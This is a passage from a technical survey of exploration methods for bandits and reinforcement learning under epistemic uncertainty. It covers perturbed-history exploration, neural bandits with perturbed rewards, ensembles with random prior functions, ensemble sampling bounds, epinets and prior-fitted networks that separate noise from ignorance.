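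Suppose the agent has tried one action in one state only once, and everything else very often. Averaging removes almost all the noise except at the rare action, whose estimated value keeps the noise's full variance. The targets for earlier states that can lead there depend on this value, so their estimates vary with it. In episodes where the noise is high, the whole path to the rare action looks attractive, and the agent follows it. For this to work, the agent must reuse the same random numbers at every stage of the calculation, because fresh numbers at each stage would partly cancel along the path.

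On the 20-step chain, where dithering needs about a million episodes to reach the far end, an agent that samples value functions from the exact posterior should need at most about 40 if the far end is equally likely to hold a reward or a penalty. This figure grows only linearly with the chain's length.

For small problems in which the agent stores a separate value for each of C state-action pairs, Osband and colleagues prove that the expected regret over L episodes of H steps is at most of order H√(HCL), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is within a factor of √H of a known lower bound, although their bound is for an average over problems and the lower bound is for the worst problem. Russo later proved a worst-case bound for the method.

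The theorem sets the prior mean of every value to H, the highest possible return when the reward per step is at most 1. It sets the variance of the added noise to 3H², twelve times the largest possible variance of returns between 0 and H. The guarantee therefore relies on optimism about untried actions and on much more noise than exact posterior sampling would use.

### Perturbed histories in bandits

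*Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2019) replaces normal noise with coin flips. The learner first pulls every arm once. In each later round, for every real reward an arm has produced, it adds k invented rewards, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then averages each arm's real and invented rewards and pulls the arm with the highest average. It redraws the invented rewards every round.

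An arm with true mean μ has an expected perturbed average of (μ + k/2)/(k + 1), so the invented rewards do not change the ranking of the arms. They are equivalent to adding noise of variance k/4 to each real reward. Real rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so when k > 1 the invented rewards vary more than the real ones and can offset an unlucky start about as often as one occurs. Kveton and colleagues give this informal argument for k > 1 and prove their regret bound for k > 2.

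Setting k = 2 also lets the best arm recover after returning only zeros. In that case, its perturbed average is highest when every invented reward is 1, which gives k/(k + 1). The perturbed average of another arm with mean μ and many pulls stays close to (μ + k/2)/(k + 1). The best arm can overtake it only if k is greater than 2μ, and k = 2 is enough for every μ below 1.

In tests with ten arms over 10,000 rounds, averaged over 100 random problems, k = 1.1 was competitive with Thompson sampling. Both k = 1.1 and k = 2.1 had lower regret than the four other algorithms, including a standard UCB method. With k = 0.5 and rewards of 0 or 1, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. At that setting, an arm that has returned two zeros cannot overtake another arm whose average has settled above 0.25, and the arms in the test had means between 0.25 and 0.75.

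The proven regret bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is close to optimal, but it contains a factor of exp(16/(k − 2)). This factor is about 55 at k = 6 and more than 10⁶⁹ at k = 2.1, so the bound is little help in choosing k.

*Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2019), by the same group, extends the method to linear models. In each round, the learner invents k rewards for every past observation and refits a ridge regression. With d features, the regret over T rounds is at most of order d√T, apart from logarithmic factors. The learner must first pull d arms whose feature vectors together span every direction, which removes the n = 0 case. The informal argument again needs only k > 1, but the proof requires k to grow in proportion to d log T. With ten features, 10,000 rounds, a ridge strength of 1 and a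 longest feature vector of length 1, the proof would require a k of more than 600.

### Neural Bandit with Perturbed Rewards

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards*, gave the first regret analysis of perturbed refitting for neural networks. Their algorithm, Neural Bandit with Perturbed Rewards (NPR), starts from the same mirrored initial weights θ₀ as NeuralUCB. It pulls each of the K arms once and then repeats four steps:

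1. Pull the arm with the highest predicted reward.
2. Record the reward.
3. Draw a new normal random number uᵢ with standard deviation σ for every reward received so far.
4. Train the network by gradient descent to minimise ½Σ(f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ − uᵢ)² + ½ma‖θ − θ₀‖², where m is the width and a is the ridge strength.

The penalty always pulls the weights toward the same θ₀, so NPR has no random prior draw and the gap at n = 0 remains. Lemma 4.4 of the paper shows what filling it with noise alone would cost. For a very wide network, the added noise gives the prediction for an option with gradient g a variance of

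σ²(g'A⁻¹g − ag'A⁻²g)

where g includes a factor of 1/√m. This is the linear result with gradients as features. To offset possible underestimates, the noise must be large enough even in the least-observed direction. Let λ be the K-th largest eigenvalue of A after the initial pulls. The lemma then requires

σ = α/√(1 − a/λ)

where α bounds how far the real noise can have misled the fit, in units of √(g'A⁻¹g).

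If the initial pulls contribute q to the weakest of these directions, then λ = a + q. With a = 1, the factor multiplying α is 1.4 for q = 1 and about 10 for q = 0.01. It grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite amount of noise is enough for a direction the learner has never observed. The initial pull of every arm guarantees some data in all K directions, provided no arm's gradient is a combination of the others'. With the required noise, the prediction for any given arm then has at least a 5% chance of reaching the arm's true expected reward, apart from a small approximation error, and the regret proof requires only this.

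Raising σ is a crude substitute for a prior draw, which adds variation mainly where data are missing. NPR applies the same σ to every reward, so a tenfold increase meant for one direction with little data also multiplies the variance by 100 in directions that are already well estimated.

As for NeuralUCB, total regret is at most of order d̃√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d̃ is the effective dimension and T is the number of rounds. The constants make this bound too large to be informative for a run of realistic length. With 100 arms, 10,000 rounds, a ridge strength of 1 and an effective dimension of 1, the bound exceeds 800,000, although regret cannot exceed 10,000. One of the conditions on network width grows as T¹³, which is 10⁵² for 10,000 rounds, before constants.

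The synthetic experiments used 100 arms with 50 features each, and the learner chose from a random 20 arms in each round. The expected reward was a nonlinear function of the features, quadratic in one experiment and bell-shaped in another, and the real reward noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The networks had 64 units per hidden layer and 7,460 parameters, small enough for NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling to use the full matrix. Averaged over 10 runs of 10,000 rounds, NPR had about the same regret as these two methods and clearly less than their diagonal versions, while linear methods did much worse.

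With 128 units per layer, the full matrix no longer fitted in the GPU's memory, and NPR again had less regret than the diagonal versions. On six classification data sets turned into bandit problems, NPR did better than or about as well as the best neural competitor. The diagonal approximation hurt performance a little on a data set about the space shuttle and a lot on one about mushrooms.

These results are good evidence that NPR can replace the full matrix, but weaker evidence that its noise caused the exploration. Jia and colleagues used the first 1,000 rounds to choose σ from values between 1 and 0.0001, and at the lower end the learner is practically greedy. Their listed baselines do not include the same network trained without noise. The theorem also assumes K fixed feature vectors, but the classification tests use a new example each round, so pulling each class once leaves many directions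 unobserved.

NPR saves time when choosing an arm because it computes only predictions. However, it must refit to the whole history in each round, which Jia and colleagues say takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Even one pass through the history per round means processing about 50 million training examples over 10,000 rounds. NeuralUCB can postpone retraining and still update its bonus after every observation, whereas NPR keeps acting on the same random draw until it retrains.

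### Noise scale, warm starts and incomplete training

In the linear model, the added noise should have the same variance as the real noise, but the learner seldom knows that variance. Adding too much noise is safer than adding too little. Too much wastes trials, but the spread still shrinks as data accumulate, whereas too little can make the learner permanently abandon the best arm, as with k = 0.5.

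A second difficulty is that refitting must go far enough for the model to follow each new set of noise values. Training usually continues from the previous weights, a warm start, because this is faster than starting again. Suppose a learner has n observations of one option and each round of training leaves a fraction r of the distance to the new noisy average. The estimate then mixes the current noise with noise from earlier rounds, and its variance is

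(1 − r)/(1 + r) × τ²/n

If training covers half the distance to the minimum each time, the variance is a third of the correct value. If it covers a tenth, the variance is about 5% of the correct value, and successive estimates have a correlation of 0.9. The learner then explores too little, and its estimates change too slowly. More gradient steps fix this in the linear model, where the loss has a single minimum. In a network, the starting weights can also affect which solution training reaches, so even long training from a warm start may return to a similar function each time.

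Real noise may also differ between options, so no single τ is right for all of them. The bootstrap avoids this problem by resampling the data instead of adding noise to the targets. An average of resampled outcomes varies more where the outcomes are more scattered, so the spread adjusts to the local noise. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the bootstrap for this reason, but points out its weakness in tasks where rewards are rare. If every reward so far has been zero, every resampled data set contains only zero rewards, and the refitted networks may predict zero everywhere.

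### Reweighting the data under a Dirichlet process prior

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) combines reweighting with invented data points. It uses a Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions, to describe which distribution might have produced the data. The process has two settings, a base distribution that generates data points considered plausible before any observations and a concentration α that determines how much those points count.

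To draw one sample from the posterior, the learner adds invented points with random inputs and outcomes to the n real observations, then gives every point a random weight. On average, the invented points receive (α + 1)/(α + 1 + n) of the total weight, a share that falls as real data accumulate. The learner then trains a network to convergence on the weighted loss, and that network is the posterior sample.

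The random weights on the real data serve the same purpose as target noise. Without invented points, the variance of the weighted average of n outcomes is the variance of those outcomes divided by n + 1, so the learner does not require the noise variance as an input. The invented points replace the prior draw by changing what the network predicts where there are no data.

Vashishtha tested the method on 300 points arranged in a ring around an empty center. The next table gives the epistemic uncertainty in each region, measured by BALD in nats. Each estimate for the new method comes from ten sampled networks.

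| Method | In the hole | On the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Variational inference over the weights | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The Dirichlet process method distinguishes the two regions most clearly. But a value of 1.41 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 in the predictions, and this spread in the region without data largely reflects Vashishtha's choice to draw the invented outcomes with a standard deviation of 1.5. The test shows that the prior affects predictions in that region, but not that 1.2 is the right amount of uncertainty. Training the ten networks took 5.9 seconds, about as long as training the ensembles, so the method saves no computation when a search needs a variance for UCB.

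Thompson sampling needs only one sampled function at a time, so an agent can use a single network. Vashishtha's agent, DP-DQN, updates its network before each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. It was tested on Deep Sea, which lays out the chain problem as a grid. With 20 moves per episode, DP-DQN solved the task in all ten runs, after an average of 602 episodes. Bootstrapped DQN with random priors, which trains 20 networks, needed 5,210 episodes. With 50 moves per episode, DP-DQN needed 1,925. Without the invented points, DP-DQN solved none of the ten 20-move runs, because reweighting zero rewards leaves them at zero. A Bayesian last layer also failed in every run.

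DP-DQN only approximates the posterior sampling in the regression test. Before each 20-move episode, it takes ten gradient steps, starting from the previous weights, on small batches of real data plus 50 invented transitions. It also replaces n with a counter that increases only when outcomes differ from the network's predictions. With the true n, thousands of uninformative transitions would shrink the invented ones' weight to almost nothing before the agent found the reward.

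The method also did well on other tasks. On the wheel bandit, where large rewards occur only in a rare part of the input space, its regret over 1,500 steps was 2,803, compared with 4,309 for an ensemble with random priors. In driving an underpowered car up a hill, it took about as many episodes as Bootstrapped DQN. On another chain task, the agent found the best policy in its first episode, but this is weak evidence of exploration because the invented transitions already gave the correct action a reward of about 1 and the wrong one about 0.

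On Deep Sea, the invented transitions are optimistic, though they contain no information about the route. Their rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, while the penalty for each correct move is only 0.0005. When Vashishtha drew the rewards from a normal distribution with mean zero instead, the agent never solved the 20-move version. When he used the highest of ten such draws, which raises the mean to about 1.5, the agent solved it in every run, after an average of 612 episodes. The random priors in the competing ensemble are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, so optimism, rather than a better approximation to the posterior, may explain much of the nearly ninefold advantage.

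## How do ensembles and random priors represent ignorance?

Perturbed refitting trains a new model before every choice, mostly repeating work on the same data. An ensemble avoids this repetition by training several models side by side and keeping them from one choice to the next. Each member fits the data differently, and the search uses their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. This requires no matrix of gradients, and every layer can differ between members. However, training takes more compute as members are added, and disagreement is informative only if it arises because the data don't settle the prediction.

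### How a search uses disagreement

Let f₁(x), …, f_M(x) be the predictions of M members for option x, and let f̄(x) be their average. The ensemble's estimate of the epistemic variance is

σ²(x) = [(f₁(x) − f̄(x))² + … + (f_M(x) − f̄(x))²] / (M − 1)

A UCB search adds κσ(x) to f̄(x). Thompson sampling doesn't need the variance, because the learner picks one ensemble member at random and chooses the option with that member's highest prediction. In reinforcement learning, the learner keeps using the same member until the episode ends.

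Suppose three members predict 1, 2 and 3 for option A, and all three predict 2.5 for option B. A greedy search picks B because A's average is only 2. A UCB search with κ = 1 picks A, which scores 3. Thompson sampling picks A a third of the time.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods and made them a standard tool for measuring uncertainty. In a **deep ensemble**, each network starts from different random weights and predicts a distribution of outcomes, described for example by a mean and a variance. Only the disagreement between the predicted means matters for exploration, because the predicted variances describe noise.

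### What makes the members differ

Ensemble members can differ in their initial weights, the observations they train on, the noise added to their targets, and their random priors. The linear model with a single direction, observed n times, shows what each source contributes. In the next table, the noise and prior variances are both 1, and the resampling figures are averages over possible data sets.

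| Source of variation | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 9 | n = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, trained to an exact fit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled data | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.0098 |
| Target noise | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Random prior | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Target noise and random prior | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Exact posterior | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Nearly all of the correct variance comes from target noise or resampling where data are plentiful, but it has to come from the initial weights or a prior where there are no data. In a linear model, initial weights seem to do as well as a prior there, but only because training never moves a weight that the data do not involve. In a neural network, inputs share weights, so training on one region also changes the predictions elsewhere and can erase the initial differences between ensemble members.

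Tests on neural networks are consistent with this. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) report in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that ensembles needed prior functions to do well on synthetic problems with little data. They recommend resampling when the amount of label noise varies between inputs.

### Bootstrapped DQN

Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, applied ensembles to deep Q-learning. To save computation, their agent uses one shared network with K output heads, each of which estimates the value of every action. The agent picks a head at random before each episode and chooses actions by that head's estimates until the episode ends. Each head computes its training targets from its own estimate of the next state's value, so a head that overestimates a distant state also learns to overestimate the states that lead there.

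Two variants of this agent had the same architecture. One drew a new head at every step, and the other combined the heads into a single policy. Only the original agent, which kept one head for the whole episode, performed well on long chains. The heads could represent uncertainty in all three agents, so the advantage came from following one head consistently.

On 49 Atari games, an agent with ten heads reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than ordinary deep Q-learning. Its peak performance was about the same, and it ran roughly 20% slower. Osband and colleagues had planned to train each head on a random part of the data, but performance was similar whatever share each head received, so they trained every head on all the data, without resampling. They suggest that small differences in the initial weights grew because each head trained on its own targets. They warn that initial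 weights will not be enough in every task and that some tasks may need a more rigorous prior, such as artificial data.

### Why resampling fails when every reward is zero

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates the problem with a small regression on eleven points evenly spaced between −1 and 1. The outcome is 5 at the rightmost point and 0 at the others. An ordinary ensemble fitted every point exactly, and its members hardly disagreed anywhere. A bootstrapped ensemble disagreed widely to the right of the data, because some resamples leave out the rightmost point. To the left, where all nearby outcomes are 0, it had almost no uncertainty, however far the input was from the data.

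If an agent has never received a reward, training tends to bring every ensemble member's predictions near zero everywhere, because lowering a prediction at one input also lowers it at similar inputs. It then makes no difference which member the agent follows. When exploratory moves incur a small penalty, every member predicts a higher value for staying put.

In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer of the paper doubted that the value zero caused the effect and wondered whether the same thing would happen if the outcomes on the left were 1. The reviewer is right, since resampling any set of identical outcomes produces no variation. Zero matters most in practice because, as the reviewer also noted, many returns are zero when rewards are rare.

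### Random prior functions

The remedy in the 2018 paper is to give each member a second network with random weights that never change. The algorithm repeats four steps for each member k:

1. Draw random initial weights for a trainable network f_k.
2. Make a separate copy of the data for this member, by adding normal noise to the outcomes or by resampling.
3. Draw a random network p_k, the prior function, and freeze it.
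4. Train f_k so that the sum f_k(x) + p_k(x) fits the member's copy of the data.

The member's prediction is the sum f_k + p_k. If every observed reward is zero, training makes f_k cancel p_k at the observed inputs, but not necessarily elsewhere. For example, if p_k is 0.8 at an observed input, training brings f_k to −0.8 there. If f_k is also about −0.8 at an unfamiliar input where p_k is 1.5, the member predicts about 0.7 there, even though every observed reward was zero.

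Another member has a different prior function and may predict −0.7 for the same input. If each of 20 members is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that none is too high is about one in a million. For exploration, it is enough that, for each new state, some member overestimates the state's value and the agent eventually follows that member. The prior functions do not need to resemble the true values or lead to a good policy.

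In Q-learning, the sum replaces the value estimate on both sides of the equation. With γ as the discount factor, member k minimises

Σ [r + γ max (f_k + p_k)(s′, a′) − (f_k + p_k)(s, a)]²

where the maximum is over the next action a′ and uses an older copy of f_k. Each observed transition has a 50% chance of entering a given member's data.

The NIPS reviewer objected that an ensemble trained with squared-error loss would learn only means and so lose its spread, as in Lemma 2. The reviewer withdrew the objection after learning that each member uses only its own estimate as a target, which avoids the problem.

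### The chain, cartpole and Montezuma experiments

The main test in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* is the chain problem on an N × N grid. The agent drops one row with each move, and each move to the right subtracts 0.01/N from the return, so a perfect episode returns 0.99. An agent acting at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes to find the reward. The experiments used values of N from 5 to 60, ensembles of 20 members, 5 random seeds and up to 500,000 episodes.

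"Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning" compared three versions of Bootstrapped DQN on chains of length N. One had no prior, one penalised each member's weights for moving away from their random starting values, and one used additive prior functions. All three did much better than dithering, but only the version with additive priors scaled to long chains. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, so doubling N required about eight times as many episodes. For random behaviour, doubling N squares the number of episodes.

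Changing the strength of the weight penalty made little difference. Adding ensemble members helped, but the benefit levelled off fairly early. An agent with a bonus for rarely visited states did much worse than one with the additive prior, even though it had the exact visit counts.

Penalising the weights and adding a prior function are equivalent in a linear model, by Lemma 3, because adding two linear functions is the same as adding their weights. In a neural network, adding the weights is not the same as adding the functions. For example, if f(x) = v max(0, wx) and x is positive, two copies with v = w = 1 sum to 2x, while a single network with the summed weights, v = w = 2, gives 4x.

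The additive version benefits from imposing the prior on the outputs instead of the weights, and the authors hypothesise that training a separate network by gradient descent may also regularise the output better. The size of the prior may also explain part of the gap. The additive version multiplied its prior functions by an adjustable factor, which worked best at about 10. The penalised version used its initial weights as the prior, so enlarging the prior would also have changed how the network trains.

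The second test was a version of cartpole, in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The pole starts hanging down, and the agent loses 0.1 in reward for moving the cart. It earns a reward only while the pole is upright and nearly still and the cart is near the centre. Only the ensemble with prior functions learned the task. Ordinary deep Q-learning, the ensemble without priors and D4PG, a leading algorithm for continuous control, never achieved a positive reward. The agent ended up not moving when the prior functions were too small, but took longer to unlearn larger ones.

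The last test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which even a good player can go hundreds of steps without a reward. Prior functions again made a large difference, averaged over three seeds. But the NIPS reviewer noted that the researchers had apparently tuned the ensemble with priors and not the one without. The reviewer also noted that two methods based on visit counts had already scored about 3,500 and 3,000, close to the new method's best result. The experiment is evidence that priors help this kind of agent in a complex game, but not that agents with priors explore the game better than agents that use visit counts.

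### Anchored ensembles

Other researchers developed the weight-based version separately. In an **anchored ensemble**, the method of *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018), each member draws a random set of weights from the prior, its anchor, and pays a penalty for moving away from it. With n observations, member j minimises

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θⱼ))² + (1/n)(s²/v)‖θⱼ − anchorⱼ‖²

where s² is the noise variance and v is the prior variance of each weight. The weights that the data do not constrain stay near their anchors, which differ between members. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) credits this variety for the method's ability to represent uncertainty where data are scarce.

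The loss has no target noise, so in the linear example an anchored ensemble matches the row for a random prior alone. Its variance is correct with no data, half the correct value after one observation, and a tenth of the correct value after nine. According to *Which Model to Trust* (2021), the inventors proved that the members are samples from the true posterior under two conditions that neural networks partly meet, and their estimates came very close to those of a Gaussian process. The one-weight example does not meet these conditions. A search with noisy outcomes would also need target noise, or its estimates would be too confident for options it has tried only a few times.

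Weight penalties performed poorly on the chain, but that experiment used the initial weights as the anchor. Anchored ensembles draw the two independently, so the result is not a direct test of them.

### Ensemble sampling and the number of members

*Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) turned the ensemble into a general bandit algorithm. The learner draws M models from the prior. In each round, it picks one at random, takes the best option under that model and observes the outcome. It then updates every model with the outcome plus a noise value drawn separately for that model. The noise values stay fixed, so the learner never has to refit a model from scratch. For neural networks, the paper combines noisy targets with a penalty for moving each model away from its own draw from the prior.

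Each linear model would be an exact posterior sample if the sequence of options were fixed in advance. In practice, the models' predictions determine which options are tried, the models are then trained on the results, and a small ensemble may never try some options. Suppose the best known option is worth 1, and the members' predicted values for an untried option come from a standard normal distribution. Thompson sampling draws a new value each round, so it has a 16% chance of trying the option each round and takes about six rounds on average to do so. An ensemble never tries the option unless at least one member's prediction for it is above 1. The chance that none is above 1 is 60% with three members, 18% with ten and 0.6% with thirty.

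Experiments with neural networks suggest similar ensemble sizes. On a bandit whose rewards came from a two-layer network, Russo and colleagues found that 30 members performed very well. Smaller ensembles were greedier, which can help in short runs but can also make the agent settle on a poor option too early. On the Atari game Breakout, a few heads gave most of the benefit of Bootstrapped DQN.

Proving how many members are enough took almost a decade, even for linear bandits. Lu and Van Roy gave a bound in which the number of members grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T, but *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) notes that the proof was wrong. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) matched Thompson sampling's regret, averaged over problems, with about KT/d members for K options with d features. For 100 options with 30 features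 over 10,000 rounds, this is more than 30,000 members, which is too many to be practical. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) reduced the number to the order of d log T, but its regret bound was worse than Thompson sampling's by a factor of about d.

Janz and colleagues removed that factor. Their regret bound is of order d^(3/2)√T, ignoring logarithms, the same as for Thompson sampling. They also proved that on some problems, an ensemble with d/2 or fewer members has linear regret, of at least T/4, with probability at least 1/2.

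Suppose the options are all the vectors of length at most 1. The best option according to each member's weights then points in the same direction as those weights, and each observation changes the weights only along directions already tried. The learner therefore never leaves the subspace spanned by the M initial weight vectors. If this subspace contains only half of the true weight vector's squared length, the learner can earn at most 0.71 when the best option earns 1, so it loses at least 0.29 every round.

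*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) comes closer to this lower limit by drawing new noise for all members whenever the matrix A has grown substantially in some direction. An unlucky set of members then does not last for the whole run, and about d log d + d log log T members are enough. With 30 features and 10,000 rounds, 178 members with redrawn noise had about the same regret as 553 members with fixed noise, and the run took 0.18 seconds instead of 0.26.

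Both ensemble sizes leave out the constants in the formulas. With its constant of 2,000, the theorem by Janz and colleagues would require about 1.1 million members for the same problem, so the theory still does not explain why small ensembles work so well. The refresh also takes little computation only because a linear learner can derive the right noise distribution from A, while a neural network would have to retrain its members on new noise.

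### Joint predictions

An ensemble also represents how the uncertainties about different options are related. Suppose a surrogate gives options A and B each a 50% chance of success. The next table shows two situations that fit these predictions.

| Outcome | Two independent coin flips | One unknown cause decides both |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 25% | 50% |
| Only A succeeds | 25% | 0% |
| Only B succeeds | 25% | 0% |
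| Both fail | 25% | 50% |

Trying option A once reveals the outcomes of both A and B if one unknown cause determines them, but it gives no information about B if the outcomes are independent coin flips. Only a joint prediction, which assigns a probability to each combination of outcomes, distinguishes these two cases.

Suppose two options each have a predicted 50% chance of success. An ordinary network multiplies these separate predictions, so the probability that both succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. An ensemble multiplies the predictions within each member and then averages the products. If one of two members predicts success for both options and the other predicts failure for both, the average prediction for each option is still 50%, but the probability that both succeed is (1 × 1 + 0 × 0)/2 = 50%.

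Osband, Wen and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a drawing that people might label a rabbit or a duck. If a network gives each label a probability of 50%, people may disagree about the drawing, or the network may not have seen enough data. The joint probability it assigns to two labels for the same drawing distinguishes these cases. They prove that a model can predict single outcomes almost perfectly and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas sufficiently accurate joint predictions guarantee nearly optimal decisions.

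### The epinet, a cheaper substitute for an ensemble

An **epistemic neural network** is any network f(x, z) that takes a random index z as a second input. Each value of z gives one plausible function, and the variation across z represents epistemic uncertainty. In an ensemble, z is the member's number. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws z once and uses it to evaluate every option.

The **epinet** is a small network that adds this kind of index to an existing model:

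f(x, z) = b(x) + e(h(x), z) + p(h(x), z)

Here b is the ordinary base network, h(x) is usually its last-layer features, e is a small trainable network, and p is a small random network that stays fixed, like a prior function. Training the epinet does not change the base network's features. The learner can sample many functions with a single pass through the base network because only e and p depend on z.

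For regression, the training loss can include target noise in the form

(f(xᵢ, z) − yᵢ − s cᵢ'z)²

where cᵢ is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed for observation i, and z is normal. The noise cᵢ'z changes at every training step, as z does. In an ordinary network, such noise would average out, because the network has to give one answer for all noise values. The epinet receives z as an input, so it can fit a different noisy copy of the data for each z. In the linear case, Osband and colleagues prove that the resulting functions approach exact posterior samples as the number of dimensions of z grows.

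Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Identical images almost always have the same label, so they left out the target noise, and the variation came from the fixed random part. The epinet, with a 30-dimensional index and 50 hidden units in its trainable part, barely changed the accuracy of single predictions. Its joint predictions were far better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks, although the whole model had fewer parameters than two of those networks. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found that the advantage in joint predictions persisted when the test images differed from the training images.

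The ImageNet epinet also partly avoids feature collapse. Its fixed part includes small random networks that take the image as input, so two images with the same last-layer features can still get different uncertainty estimates. However, the trainable part receives only the features and the index, so it cannot fully cancel these differences even for familiar images.

### Do the members of large networks agree too much?

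An ensemble is useful only if its members disagree where data are missing, and there is evidence that larger networks disagree less. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. The average of M independent networks has 1/M the variance of a single network, so averaging 64 networks leaves about 1.6% of the variance. In a regression with four data points, the disagreement between these averages shrank even far from the data, although the individual networks disagreed as much as before.

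Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like an average of many smaller ones. Ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits disagreed less as the networks became wider, both on digits and on unfamiliar images of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then selected ten sub-networks from one wide network, without retraining their weights, and they disagreed nearly as much as a trained ensemble. This is consistent with the averaging idea, but Kirsch acknowledges that it does not prove that averaging causes wider networks to disagree less.

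The loss of disagreement is less harmful if it affects all inputs equally. In the digit experiment, disagreement shrank overall as the networks got wider, but it became slightly better at separating digits from clothing. A UCB search could compensate for the smaller disagreement with a larger κ. Thompson sampling has no such factor by default, so it would become greedier.

Kirsch also connects the effect to the neural tangent kernel, arguing that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function whatever their initial weights, but this is true only if they also start from the same function, such as zero. In the linear approximation of a wide network, the prediction includes the initial function f(x; θ₀), and training removes its influence only where the data determine the answer. At infinite width, all ensemble members have the same gradient features, but members with different initial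 functions can still disagree where there are no data.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected objects, converged to very similar functions from different initial weights. When the test inputs shifted and errors grew, the ensemble members still mostly agreed, and the ensemble improved the log-likelihood by less than 3% over a single network. On one data set, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty predicted better, so the networks' agreement there did not mean they had already learned the function.

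These ensembles relied on independent initial weights for their diversity, which training can erase. Random prior functions are a natural remedy because training cannot change them, and engineers can scale them up if the ensemble members agree too much. An engineer who sets this scale is also deciding how much the members disagree where there are no data, as a Bayesian does when setting the prior variance in the linear model. In both cases, only further trials can show whether the choice was reasonable.

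## Can a model's predicted distribution, or noise inside the network, separate ignorance from randomness?

A single network can produce a spread of predicted values in two ways, both of which take less compute than training an ensemble. The network can predict a distribution of outcomes for each option instead of one value, or random noise can act on its units or weights so that every pass gives a slightly different prediction. Either spread is useful for exploration only if it is large where data are missing and shrinks as data arrive.

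### One distribution, many splits

A surrogate's predicted distribution can be exactly right given the data and still not determine how much of its variance is epistemic. *Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proves this by construction. Suppose the surrogate predicts that an option's next outcome is normal with mean m and variance 4. For any a between 0 and 4, the option's noiseless value could be normal with mean m and variance a, and the noise could be independent and normal with mean zero and variance 4 − a. Their sum has the predicted distribution whatever a is, so infinitely many splits between epistemic variance and noise variance fit the same prediction.

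A learner should search differently under these splits. By the earlier formula for the shift in the posterior mean, one trial of this option changes its predicted value by a standard deviation of 1.5 if a is 3, but only 0.5 if a is 1. A learner that has the posterior over functions can use the law of total variance to find the split, but the outcome distribution is already an average over that posterior, so it doesn't determine the split by itself.

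The proof applies directly to prior-fitted networks, or PFNs. Engineers train a PFN once, on a very large number of synthetic data sets. It then takes a new data set and a new input and outputs a distribution for the outcome in a single pass, without further training. Its training targets are noisy outcomes, so even a perfect PFN need not separate the two variances. Bergna and colleagues note that their result concerns one input at a time, and that further assumptions or direct supervision can still separate them.

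We can get the answer indirectly from an ideal PFN. If we add an imagined outcome for the option to the data, one unit above the predicted mean, the predicted mean should rise by a/4, which is 0.75 for a = 3 and 0.25 for a = 1. But real training sets seldom repeat an input exactly, so a trained PFN may get the size of this rise wrong even when its ordinary predictions are good.

### Training on tasks with known noise

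Bergna and colleagues train their decoupled PFN on synthetic tasks generated by a program. For each task, the program draws a noiseless function and a noise variance for every input, then adds the noise to produce the data, so the true values of both are available for training. The network has one output for the distribution of the noiseless value and another for the noise variance, and a separate loss term trains each one on the true values. A third loss term penalizes poor predictions of the noisy outcome from the two outputs combined. On a real problem, the network receives only noisy data, like any other PFN.

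They adapted two existing models for tabular data, TabICL and TabPFN. For each, they also trained a baseline from the same starting weights and on the same synthetic tasks, but with only noisy targets. In Bayesian optimisation, all four models used the logarithm of expected improvement, which the decoupled models computed from the distribution of the noiseless value and the baselines from the distribution of noisy outcomes.

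The first test tuned two to four settings of standard machine-learning models on eight problems, with 100 evaluations per run. Most of the problems were deliberately noisy, and in six the noise depended on one of the settings. The decoupled TabICL had the best average rank among eight methods, 2.50 compared with 3.62 for its competitor, and the lower average regret on five of the eight problems. The decoupled TabPFN had the lower average regret on only four, so the benefit was not consistent across models. Most of the differences were smaller than the standard deviation over the ten runs.

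On five standard test functions, which are smooth and mostly free of noise, the average ranks were 2.60 against 2.80 for the TabPFN pair and 3.60 against 4.60 for the TabICL pair. A smaller advantage is expected here, because the total variance is nearly all epistemic when there is little noise.

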